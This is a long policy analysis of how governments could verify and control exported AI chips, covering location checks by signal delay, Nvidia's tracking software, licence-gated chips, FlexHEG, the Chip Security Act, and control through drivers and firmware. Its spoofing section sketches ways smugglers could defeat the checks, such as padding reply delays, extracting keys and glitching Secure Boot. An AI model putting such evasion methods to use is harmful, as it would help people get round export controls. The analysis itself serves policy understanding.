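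Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres, according to CNAS. Google designs, owns and checks these chips, so if it also holds the signing keys, an attestation gives a regulator little more than Google's own word. A regulator could learn more if an outside body received the public keys and reference values and could query the chips itself.

On 9 November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of its latest chip for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a computer is processing it. Normally the data has to be decrypted in memory first. The 8tx works with an AMD server processor and will be available in 2027. Google is aiming it at government agencies and companies in regulated industries. Amin Vahdat, Google's chip chief, described the encryption in a Bloomberg interview published in The Straits Times as *Google escalates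 Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), but he did not explain who would verify the chip or hold its keys.

Confidential computing both helps and hinders government oversight. It usually brings better attestation, because customers want proof that the protection is on before they send their data. But it also hides the customer's work from the cloud operator, and so from officials who rely on the operator's records.

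### Measuring distance by delay

Researchers favour locating accelerators with a method that relies on the speed of light, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centres and anyone with physical control of the building could fake them.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a random number to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

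maximum distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. A regulator that has to be certain needs the larger figure, because radio links can carry signals at almost that speed.

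Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signed reply within about 13 milliseconds rules out China even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor, since it could equally be in Sumatra. With several landmarks, each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

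Replies take longer than light would need to cover the distance, because cables bend, routers hold packets in queues and the chip needs time to compute a signature. If these delays add five milliseconds, a chip next to the landmark could appear to be up to 750 km away. The delays can only make the circle too large, so they can't make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply within about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. That leaves almost no time for routing the messages or signing the reply.

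Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using Google Cloud Run, an ordinary rented computing service, for the landmark servers. This suggests that the basic exchange doesn't need a new chip or a special network of servers. The demonstration is weaker evidence that the method would work against an operator who is trying to cheat.

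The costs look small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia's data-centre business brings in the larger sum in revenue about every 20 minutes. Transformer cites research estimating that the necessary firmware update would cost less than a million dollars. Mulligan says a smaller network would be enough if officials concentrated on countries where smuggling is common.

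These estimates cover the equipment but not the staff needed to investigate failed checks. Someone at BIS would have to find out why a chip had failed, and the agency has few staff to spare.

### Spoofing, imprecision and new weaknesses

A chip in China could not reply fast enough to pass as one in Malaysia, but a smuggler could delay every reply until the chip's possible location covered most of the globe. Supporters of the method say such delays would look suspicious. That is true when a chip that used to answer in five milliseconds now takes 200, though an overloaded network can cause the same slowdown for an hour or two. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes most innocent delays.

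A chip's failure to respond to a check is harder to interpret. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken down, be waiting in a warehouse or be in a secure facility with no internet connection. A regulator can treat the lack of a response as a warning only if the owner has a duty to explain it.

A more serious attack would be to copy the private key out of a chip. Smugglers could then load the key onto a server in Malaysia and have it respond to location checks while the chip ran in China. Petrie told Mulligan that the key is very small and hard to remove, but smugglers can work on the chip for as long as they like. CNAS warns that commercial protections of this kind usually can't withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

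Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on Secure Boot in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can pass when it should fail. The altered firmware might then misuse the key without the attacker having to extract it.

How much an attack on location checks matters depends on whether it can be used on many chips. Each chip has its own key, so a method that took a laboratory a week per chip would not hide a shipment of 10,000, but software that exploited a flaw shared by a whole generation of chips would. Location checks are therefore more useful against traders who move large quantities for profit than against a state that needs to hide a few hundred chips and can afford a laboratory.

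Critics also fear that the checks would create new security weaknesses. They point to the Clipper chip, an American design of the 1990s with a back door that let officials read encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, replies that a timing check would reveal nothing about the customer's data or the chip's exact position. He is right about the messages exchanged in the check, but any new code that accepts messages from a network can contain bugs. The risk grows if the same channel can also switch the chip off.

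Even a perfect location check shares the gap in export licences, because chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia will pass every test.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called mandatory security mechanisms for chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia has since required a version of these mechanisms from some customers, which makes the association's position harder to defend.

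Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for managing data centres. Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. The software also cannot disable a chip or change its behaviour.

In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is meant to let these customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, according to Mint's *Nvidia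 announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*.

Coverage is still low. Nvidia puts it at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 6.8 million H100-class and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is around 1.5% of those and a smaller share of the total once later sales are included. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish a customer that ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious sanction is to refuse that customer's next order, which is a real threat as long as demand exceeds supply.

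The location data are also weaker evidence than the attestation. The software estimates a chip's position from operating data and network delays, and it runs on servers that the customer controls. The customer may therefore be able to alter the estimate, unless the chip itself signs the timed reply. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. The company plans to continue physical checks at customers' sites.

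Nvidia's decision is decent evidence that vendors can run some form of tracking at a reasonable cost. It is weaker evidence that AMD or Google could, because they would need equivalent software and similar influence over the companies that run their chips.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Location checks tell officials that something has gone wrong, but the smuggled chip continues to work. Several researchers have proposed chips that would stop.

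The best-known version is offline licensing. A regulator or manufacturer issues a signed digital licence for a particular chip. The chip checks the signature with a stored public key, so it doesn't need a permanent connection to the issuer. The licence authorises a certain number of operations, which a meter on the chip counts. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new licence. An owner who had diverted the chip would presumably not get one.

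A licence that let an H100 run for 30 days at its full rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second would allow about 5 × 10²¹ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training a model at that threshold would use almost 20,000 of these 30-day licences, even if every chip always ran at full speed.

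A meter on one chip counts operations but can't show whether they belong to one enormous training run or to thousands of small jobs. To find out, a regulator would need to know which chips are working together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between accelerators so that each chip exchanges data only with chips whose identity it has checked. The same system could report the size of a cluster or cap it. CNAS describes a related idea, in which chips communicate at high speed only within a group of limited size. Buyers could then use the chips for small jobs but would struggle to train a leading model.

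Parts of these checks already exist. Some chip companies sell operating licences that let them remotely deactivate certain features, and Secure Boot gives manufacturers control over what firmware runs. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write new firmware for existing accelerators that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The existing hardware would limit how well this firmware could resist a determined owner.

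Licensing also creates a danger that location checks don't, because anyone who controls or steals the signing key could stop every chip that depends on it. A failure at the licensing authority might shut down computers at hospitals and banks along with the intended targets. Longer licences reduce this risk but let smuggled chips work for longer. Foreign buyers also have reason to avoid a chip that another government can turn off.

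### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, is meant to solve the trust problem by giving no single company or state control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, sets out the design.

FlexHEG adds two components to an accelerator. The guarantee processor is a separate, ideally open-source chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, check them against rules, and encrypt or sign the results. The secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If somebody breaks into it, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

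The guarantee processor could combine signed records from thousands of devices into a simple statement, such as that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations. An outsider could verify this without seeing the model or learning the exact figure. The processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing to continue a large training run without an agreed safety test. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states might have to approve them together. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might need a firmware update about every three months and would block the accelerator if none arrived.

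For simple verification, the enclosure only has to show signs of a break-in. To make promises about the future binding, it must disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about detection could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

Much of this has been proposed but not built. Secure Boot and confidential computing are existing products, and companies including Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that would produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. But nobody has shown that an enclosure can protect accelerators from a major state while leaving room for the cooling and cabling they need. Writing tests that a model's developer can't game is also an open research problem. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions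 to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, to catch the expected boom in data-centre construction, but their estimates for the most secure option show how difficult that would be. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers began serious work in December 2026, FlexHEG would cover the leading edge of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between mid-2030 and late 2034.

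A retrofit could be quicker. Many accelerators already exchange data with other servers through a network card, which could be replaced with a version that contains the guarantee processor. This would also need less help from accelerator designers, which would help if a government wanted to cover chips from several vendors. But an attacker can detach an added part more easily than one on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator.

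### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a much more modest proposal in Congress, would require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips that go abroad. It is one of the three export-control bills that Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The act defines the chips it covers by export category, including 3A090 and 4A090, rather than by manufacturer, so it would treat a Google TPU or an AMD accelerator the same as an Nvidia chip of similar power. It also covers category 5A002.z, which includes powerful computing products that would otherwise count as encryption equipment.

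The proposal has become more flexible since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. His version called for location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment, according to Transformer. Some critics argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, although a firmware update would take much less. Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, then proposed two versions as amendments to defence bills. The first, Huizenga (2025), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, was a draft from August 2025. The second, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, was a longer text from June 2026.

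| Provision | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the mechanism | To permit location verification | To allow reliable checks for illegal diversion to countries of concern |
| Study before the rule | None required | Report to Congress within 210 days |
| Deadline for the requirement | One year after enactment | One year after enactment, with a draft rule within 270 days |
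| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | The final rule may require reports when a mechanism can't rule out diversion |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require improvements that it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

The changes give the Commerce Department more discretion but require it to do more before it can act. The June text also lets the department vary requirements by region and company, and it excludes general-purpose processors and most network switches. Foundries such as TSMC are exempt unless they also design the chip, so the duty falls on designers, exporters and owners. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule by the end of that year.

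Both versions use the term "chip security mechanism" broadly. It includes a timed exchange with a landmark server and periodic visits to count the chips. A company headquartered in the United States can also certify that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them. The June text calls this certificate an attestation, although it comes from the company and involves no signature from a chip.

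Some of the technical objections therefore don't apply to this version of the bill. It doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, or mechanisms that block chips outside an approved area, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. The methods it requires must be feasible on the day it becomes law, so the department couldn't wait for FlexHEG. Before demanding anything stronger, officials would have to study the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities and the cost of defeating the mechanism. But the bill doesn't ban kill switches, and it preserves the department's other export-control powers.

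The flexibility also has a drawback. The Malaysian smuggler prepared for an audit at an agreed time, and a daily country-level ping would have caught him sooner. If the department accepts occasional audits everywhere, the law will add less than its name suggests. The June text does let officials go further by keeping a register of each exported product's location and current user, and demanding the necessary information from anyone involved in its design, sale, distribution or physical security. Such a register would cover AMD's chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia's, without requiring their hardware to produce the same kind of report.

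The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would first have to show that its existing powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the rules did not cover. Huawei's growth could eventually provide grounds for a waiver.

The Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act by early November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Her sources said in early December that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three bills, but the final text of the combined defence bill was not yet public.

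If that text resembles the June version, cloud companies will find it easiest to comply. Google could certify the TPUs in its own foreign data centres without changing the chips, because it is an American company that controls them from installation to disposal. A foreign company that buys TPUs outright would need audits, a certificate from an organisation the department considers reliable, or a location check that works on a TPU.

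## Drivers, compilers and libraries for accelerators

A Google TPU in a customer's own building can't do useful work without Google's software, and other accelerators depend on their vendors in much the same way. Vendors keep supplying software for years after selling a chip, because new models need new features and old versions turn out to have security holes. A government might therefore hope to use software to influence chips that have already been exported.

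Software can serve as a point of control if the chip needs it, one party licenses or signs it, and that party can withhold it from chips already sold. Signed firmware comes closest to meeting these conditions, followed by closed drivers. Open-source compilers do not meet them because anyone can keep, copy and change the code.

### From a PyTorch program to a working chip

Most developers write AI models in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for neural networks. The best known are PyTorch, which Meta started, and Google's JAX. Both are open source, and developers can often write a model in either without specifying the chip that will run it.

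A compiler turns that description into instructions for the hardware. According to Google's *Accelerate JAX models on Intel GPUs via PJRT* (2023), a JAX program is first converted into standard operations in a format called StableHLO, which an interface called PJRT then passes on for compilation into machine code. PyTorch programs can take a similar route to Google's chips. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records a PyTorch model as a graph of operations, translates the graph into StableHLO and passes it to Google's XLA compiler.

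The quality of this software greatly affects a chip's speed. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers, adds a constant to each result and replaces any negative results with zero. A simple program does this in three steps and writes the results to memory after each one. Better software fuses the steps, so the chip writes to memory only once. Basile and colleagues report that automatic fusion makes PyTorch programs on TPUs 50% to more than 100% faster than running one operation at a time.

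Vendors also supply libraries of hand-tuned routines for the most computationally demanding operations. The driver then reserves memory and sends the work to the chip. One part of the driver runs inside the operating system and another runs alongside the user's program.

The last step is the firmware on the chip, which Secure Boot protects. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. A small security processor starts from code that nobody can rewrite and checks the next piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the main firmware. An owner can write a new driver, but can't replace the firmware with their own without defeating this check.

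### How open the five stacks are

The five main vendors publish very different amounts of their code.

| Software stack | Compiler and libraries | Driver and firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia CUDA | Mostly closed | Operating-system part of the driver open, the rest closed |
| AMD ROCm | Almost all open | Driver open, firmware closed |
| Google XLA | General compiler open, TPU part closed | Google supplies a closed library for running TPUs |
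| Amazon Neuron | PyTorch extension and many routines open | Driver and runtime absent from Amazon's list of open code |
| Huawei CANN | Largely open, though parts of the compiler may not be | Huawei supplies the firmware |

Nvidia's software is only partly closed. The company publishes the source code of the driver modules that run inside the Linux operating system, and its Blackwell chips work only with these open modules. Anyone could find a restriction in that code, delete it and rebuild the module. But the part of the driver that runs alongside the user's program was still proprietary when Nvidia first opened the modules, according to *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules*. Even PyTorch's open compiler relies on Nvidia's closed software for the final translation into machine code.

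AMD's software stack, ROCm, is much more open. The *ROCm license* (2026) lists two exceptions that come only as binaries, meaning machine code without the source. One helps developers analyse performance and the other speeds up work on ordinary processors, so an accelerator can run a model without either. The Wikipedia article *ROCm* adds a more important exception, the GPU firmware. A customer could maintain most of ROCm without AMD's help but would still need AMD's firmware.

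XLA is open source and works with several brands of chip. Google's *PJRT Plugin to Accelerate Machine Learning* (2024) says that Apple used the PJRT interface to run JAX models on its own chips and on AMD GPUs. The code for TPUs, however, is not open, as a developer is told in *How to build for TPU ?*, a discussion on the XLA project's public site. Users get a compiled file called libtpu instead. This hardly mattered while every TPU was in Google's data centres, where Google could cut off a user by closing their account. But in the second quarter of 2026 Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Libtpu is one of the few things that Google can still withhold from those customers.

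Amazon has made the upper layers of Neuron, its AI chip software, open source. A list from its cloud division, *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*, includes the PyTorch extension and a library of routines for Trainium chips, but not the main compiler, the runtime (which manages a program while it runs) or the driver. Amazon rents out its chips rather than selling them, so controlling the data centers matters more than controlling the code.

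Huawei has opened its AI chip software in stages. CANN links AI frameworks to Huawei's Ascend chips, much as CUDA does for Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei promised to publish all of CANN's basic routines that month and the main software components in December (*Ascend*, 2025). The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) noted that the compiler might stay partly closed and that the promise applied to the existing Ascend 910B and 910C designs. In February 2026 Huawei reported that the opening was complete, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). In August it published the foundations of its compiler, with support for the newer Ascend 950 (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*).

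Publishing CANN doesn't give anyone else Huawei's signing keys. If any government used Ascend firmware to control computing power, it would almost certainly be China's.

### Old copies still work

The table applies the three conditions to each layer, for a chip that the vendor has already sold.

| Layer | Does the chip need it? | Does one party control it? | Can that party withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
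| Framework | No particular one | No | No |
| Open compiler | No particular one | No | No |
| Closed compiler and libraries | Often, at least for good performance | Yes | New versions only |
| Driver | Yes | Only the closed parts | New versions only |
| Signed firmware | Yes | Yes | New versions, or all use if the firmware requires renewal |

If a company in China had smuggled in 1,000 H100s and already had a working driver and firmware files, the chips would keep working even if Washington ordered Nvidia to cut the company off and Nvidia blocked its account. The firmware signatures would still be valid when the company restarted the chips, and no step in the start-up process described in the Linux kernel documentation requires contact with Nvidia.

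The company loses access to updates, which matters more over time because new versions of frameworks eventually stop supporting old drivers. It can't easily combine old and new pieces, since Nvidia requires the open modules to match the version of the rest of the driver. But another customer's copy of the new version may be all it needs. The firmware's signature identifies who made it, and any chip of the right type will accept it, whoever owns the chip.

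Nvidia's firmware is also widely available. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nvidia added firmware for three generations of gaming GPUs to a public collection of files for Linux. The same collection holds firmware for AMD's GPUs, including its Instinct accelerators. The outside programmers who wrote Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia's cards, still depended on Nvidia's firmware to control clock speeds on newer models, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau Patches Posted For Running On NVIDIA GSP-RM Firmware*.

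A vendor could gain stronger control by shipping firmware that stops working unless the owner renews a licence, as in the offline licensing proposals. This would work much better for future chips than for the millions already in use, because the vendor could build it into new chips before selling them but would have to persuade owners of older chips to install an update they had good reason to avoid. Rollback protection could then stop owners who installed the update from returning to the earlier firmware.

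Vendors may also be able to restrict a chip without replacing its firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell chips, the security processor manages settings, including those for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. Some of these settings remain in the chip's memory after a restart. A similar setting might limit how many chips can work together, but it would help only if the chip accepted changes from an authorised party but not from its owner.

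### Nvidia's restrictions on gaming cards

Nvidia has tried to restrict how customers use its chips through both a licence and a technical limit. Around the end of 2017, it added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan gaming cards that banned their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). Customers had been filling data centres with these cards because they were cheaper than Nvidia's professional ones. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, they did so even though Nvidia had deliberately slowed one kind of high-precision arithmetic on the cards, which newer workloads didn't need.

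Nvidia said that it had not designed the cards for data centres, while critics suspected that it wanted to sell more expensive ones. Because owners needed its driver, Nvidia had been able to place a new condition on hardware they already had. But *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post by Lambda, which sells AI computers, noted that Nvidia had not defined a data centre and that the ban applied only to drivers released after the change. An owner who kept an older driver could carry on under the old terms. The clause itself also did not stop a card from running.

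The technical limit followed in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find them. Nvidia released new cards meant to detect Ethereum mining and slow it down. The limit depended on the driver and the card's firmware working together. Nvidia soon released a test driver that mistakenly removed the limit from one model, and copies of the driver spread. Over the following year or so, mining software recovered much of the lost speed on other models, and eventually almost all of it.

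Miners had possession of the cards and a financial reason to defeat the limit, as a company with smuggled accelerators would. The limit also had to distinguish mining from other calculations, which was difficult. A rule that allowed a chip to serve AI models but not train them would face the same problem. Firmware that only checked for a valid licence would avoid it, although an owner could still look for a flaw in the check. A vendor's mistake could undo either kind of control.

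### Export law and published code

American export controls cover software as well as hardware, and sending a file abroad can count as an export. But the software categories linked to accelerators mainly cover programs for developing or producing them, so a driver that runs a finished chip doesn't fit these categories well.

The rule of November 2026 may go further, because its new control on foreign data centres covers advanced chips and computers together with "associated software and technology", according to the National Law Review. The control can also apply after the original sale, if a data centre later starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If BIS interprets associated software to include drivers and firmware, a vendor that knew about such a data centre would need permission to send it an update, which would give officials a say over chips already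 installed there. Under a narrower interpretation, most updates would continue as before.

The export regulations generally don't apply to software, such as open-source code, that its owner has published for anyone to download without restriction, though some encryption software has to meet extra conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists open-source technology among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain that remain open to China. So BIS could try to restrict a closed Nvidia library, but it has no comparable power over the public code of XLA or ROCm. Even if Congress changed the law, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Private technical help is treated differently, and an engineer who sends unpublished chip designs to a Chinese customer may well need a licence.

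The US government has used software controls successfully when a few companies kept the code closed and customers needed continuing access. One example is electronic design automation (EDA) tools, which engineers use to design chips. In 2025 BIS told the makers of these tools that they needed a licence to sell them in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. Customers usually rent EDA tools for a fixed period, so a supplier can refuse to renew them, whereas an accelerator's driver normally has no expiry date. The episode also suggests that software controls are easy to give up in negotiations, since officials can lift them quickly.

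The United States can punish its own companies for breaking these controls. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design tools, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling them to a Chinese military university and paid about $213 million in penalties. But the sales took place between 2015 and 2021, so the university had years to use the tools.

### What a licence can enforce abroad

A software licence is a private contract, and its terms can be stricter than export law. Nvidia forbids customers from exporting its software in breach of American controls. Its licence for GeForce software ends automatically if a customer breaks the terms, and the customer must then destroy every copy. Another Nvidia driver licence bans customers from bypassing technical limits or security features.

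These licence terms work best against companies with a lot to lose, such as a cloud operator that wants to stay on good terms with Nvidia because it buys new GPUs every year, or one with assets in a country whose courts would enforce the contract. They are less likely to deter a smuggler, who has already accepted a greater legal risk. To enforce a licence against a smuggler, Nvidia would have to find the user, prove a breach and win in a court that could make the user comply. A Chinese court would have little reason to help enforce American export policy. A government that relied on licence terms would also be leaving Nvidia to decide whether a case was worth the trouble.

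Nvidia has also used its licence to protect its position in software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found a clause in the terms for CUDA 11.6 and later that forbids customers from reverse-engineering the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' chips. The clause seemed to be aimed at ZLUDA, a project that runs CUDA programs on rival hardware, and at Chinese GPU makers. It doesn't stop developers from recompiling their own source code for a different chip, which is the more common way to switch.

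### What it costs to move a model

A standard PyTorch model may need few changes to run on another company's chips. PyTorch also uses the device name "cuda" for AMD's GPUs, so some programs need no changes. AMD provides tools that convert CUDA code into HIP, its own similar language. Basile and colleagues want developers to be able to move a program to a TPU by changing its initial settings to "tpu", without editing the main code.

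A program that runs on a TPU may still run inefficiently. Many models split their attention calculations, which relate each word to the others, into blocks 64 numbers wide. Basile and colleagues say that current TPUs are most efficient at widths of 128 or 256. In the simplest case, a 64-wide block would use half or a quarter of the available width. A developer can choose a different width for a new model but can't easily change it in one that is already trained. TPUs can also lose time when requests vary in length, because the compiler may have to prepare a new version of the program for each length. Google was still working on this problem in April 2026.

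Once developers have adapted a model well to a rival chip, it may run about as fast as on Nvidia's, or faster. The Ironwood TPU has a peak speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell. SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that TPUs achieve roughly 90% of their peak on transformers, the usual design for language models, while GPUs achieve 70% to 80%. At those rates, Ironwood would perform about 4,150 trillion useful operations a second and Blackwell 3,500 to 4,000 trillion. These figures are for well-tuned programs and leave out the engineers' time and the months when a newly moved model may run badly.

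The same model can also give different answers on different hardware. Computers round numbers after each step, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Over billions of operations, these differences can change which word a model produces next. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), partly because of the hardware.

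They also cite a much larger gap that Epoch AI found with GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. Its score on a set of hard science questions ranged from about 0% to 85%, depending on which company ran it. The companies' software and settings also differed, so the gap is poor evidence about chips, but it shows why a developer has to retest a model after moving it, even if the model starts without an error.

Nvidia remains the usual choice. Ríos and colleagues examined 3,876 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 and no sign of any training hardware for at least 40%. Nvidia therefore appears in at least two thirds of the models with some sign of training hardware. The true share may be a little lower, because their method treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, but programs for AMD's GPUs also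 use the word.

Developers with enough money and engineers can switch software stacks, or at least use several. Anthropic had access to roughly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by October 2025 and has also committed to using up to a million TPUs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model only on Nvidia chips. Reports cited by Ríos and colleagues suggest it trained the later V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips and now runs it on Huawei's Ascend 950. Neither case shows how much performance the developer lost or how many engineers the move required, and a smaller company might not be able to afford the same work.

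AI tools are reducing the work of moving software to other chips. In April 2026 AWS released open-source tools that help AI coding assistants write and tune routines for its Trainium chips (AWS, 2026). A month later it added one tool that moves models from Hugging Face to its chips and another that checks whether the results still match (AWS, 2026). These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the tools address rewriting code and testing the result, two expensive parts of moving. If the tools work well, dependence on CUDA should weaken even if governments never restrict CUDA.

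### Leverage and the reasons to leave

Some people in Washington argue for selling China more advanced chips so that its companies stay reliant on American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Software strengthens that argument, because a company that builds everything on CUDA needs updates as well as chips. Opponents reply that such sales fill gaps in China's own production, and that the reliance would be temporary because Beijing already promotes domestic chips and limits foreign companies once local ones can compete.

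Restricting the software would probably shorten that period. Huawei opened CANN partly to compete with Nvidia's closed system, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Open-Sources CANN Toolkit for Ascend AI GPUs* (2025). It is hard to say how much American policy contributed, since Huawei had commercial reasons to want more developers and years of chip controls had already pushed Chinese companies towards it. A ban on CUDA updates would give those companies another reason to switch. It would also worry customers in India or the Gulf, who could reasonably wonder whether they would lose access too.

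The benefit would be modest by comparison. Chinese companies would keep their Nvidia chips and old software, and would lose performance only gradually. They would also stop receiving security fixes, which could put hospitals and other users at risk without doing much to slow a well-funded AI laboratory. A shortage of Ascend chips limits how fast companies can switch to Huawei, but constraints on factory capacity and memory supply cause that shortage, and it would exist without any software restriction.

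A more promising approach would be for vendors to offer new closed drivers and firmware only to customers whose chips had recently passed a location check, and leave older versions alone. Honest customers would have little reason to leave, and smugglers would have to keep finding copies of the updates elsewhere. Google could do this with libtpu for the TPUs it sells, and Nvidia with the closed parts of CUDA. AMD would find it harder, because its customers can build most of each new ROCm release from the published code.

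## Chips designed by cloud providers

Google owns most TPUs and can cut off customers simply by closing their accounts. It can also withhold new versions of libtpu from companies that buy TPUs. In 2026 Google began supplying TPUs to other companies' data centres, and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium in late 2027. Whether governments find these chips easier to control than Nvidia's will depend largely on how many are sold this way.

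### One company as designer, owner and operator

Nvidia's chips often change hands several times before a developer uses them, and an investigator can compare each company's records with those of the next. If a reseller bought 10,000 GPUs and its customers can account for only 8,000, the other 2,000 need an explanation.

A TPU in Google's own cloud leaves a much shorter paper trail outside the company. TSMC knows how many it made and Broadcom knows how many it delivered, but Google holds all the records after that. Google never sells the chips to the people who use them, so there is no sale for a government to license. Google may still need an export licence to ship TPUs to its own data centre abroad, but the customers who later rent the chips are not party to that licence.

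When a cloud provider only rents out its chips, the government can put most of its questions to one company. Google has the customer records and can close an account, while Nvidia can't cut off access to a chip it has already sold. Smuggling is also much harder because the chips aren't for sale.

The drawback is that officials have to rely on what Google tells them. When Anthropic rents TPUs, Google is a separate company with its own records and, as a competitor, has little reason to cover for Anthropic. But nobody outside Google could notice an unusual training run when it trains its own Gemini models on TPUs. To check independently, officials would have to send inspectors or work out the amount of compute from Broadcom's deliveries and the data centre's electricity use, though those figures wouldn't show what the compute was used for.

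### Four chip programmes of very different sizes

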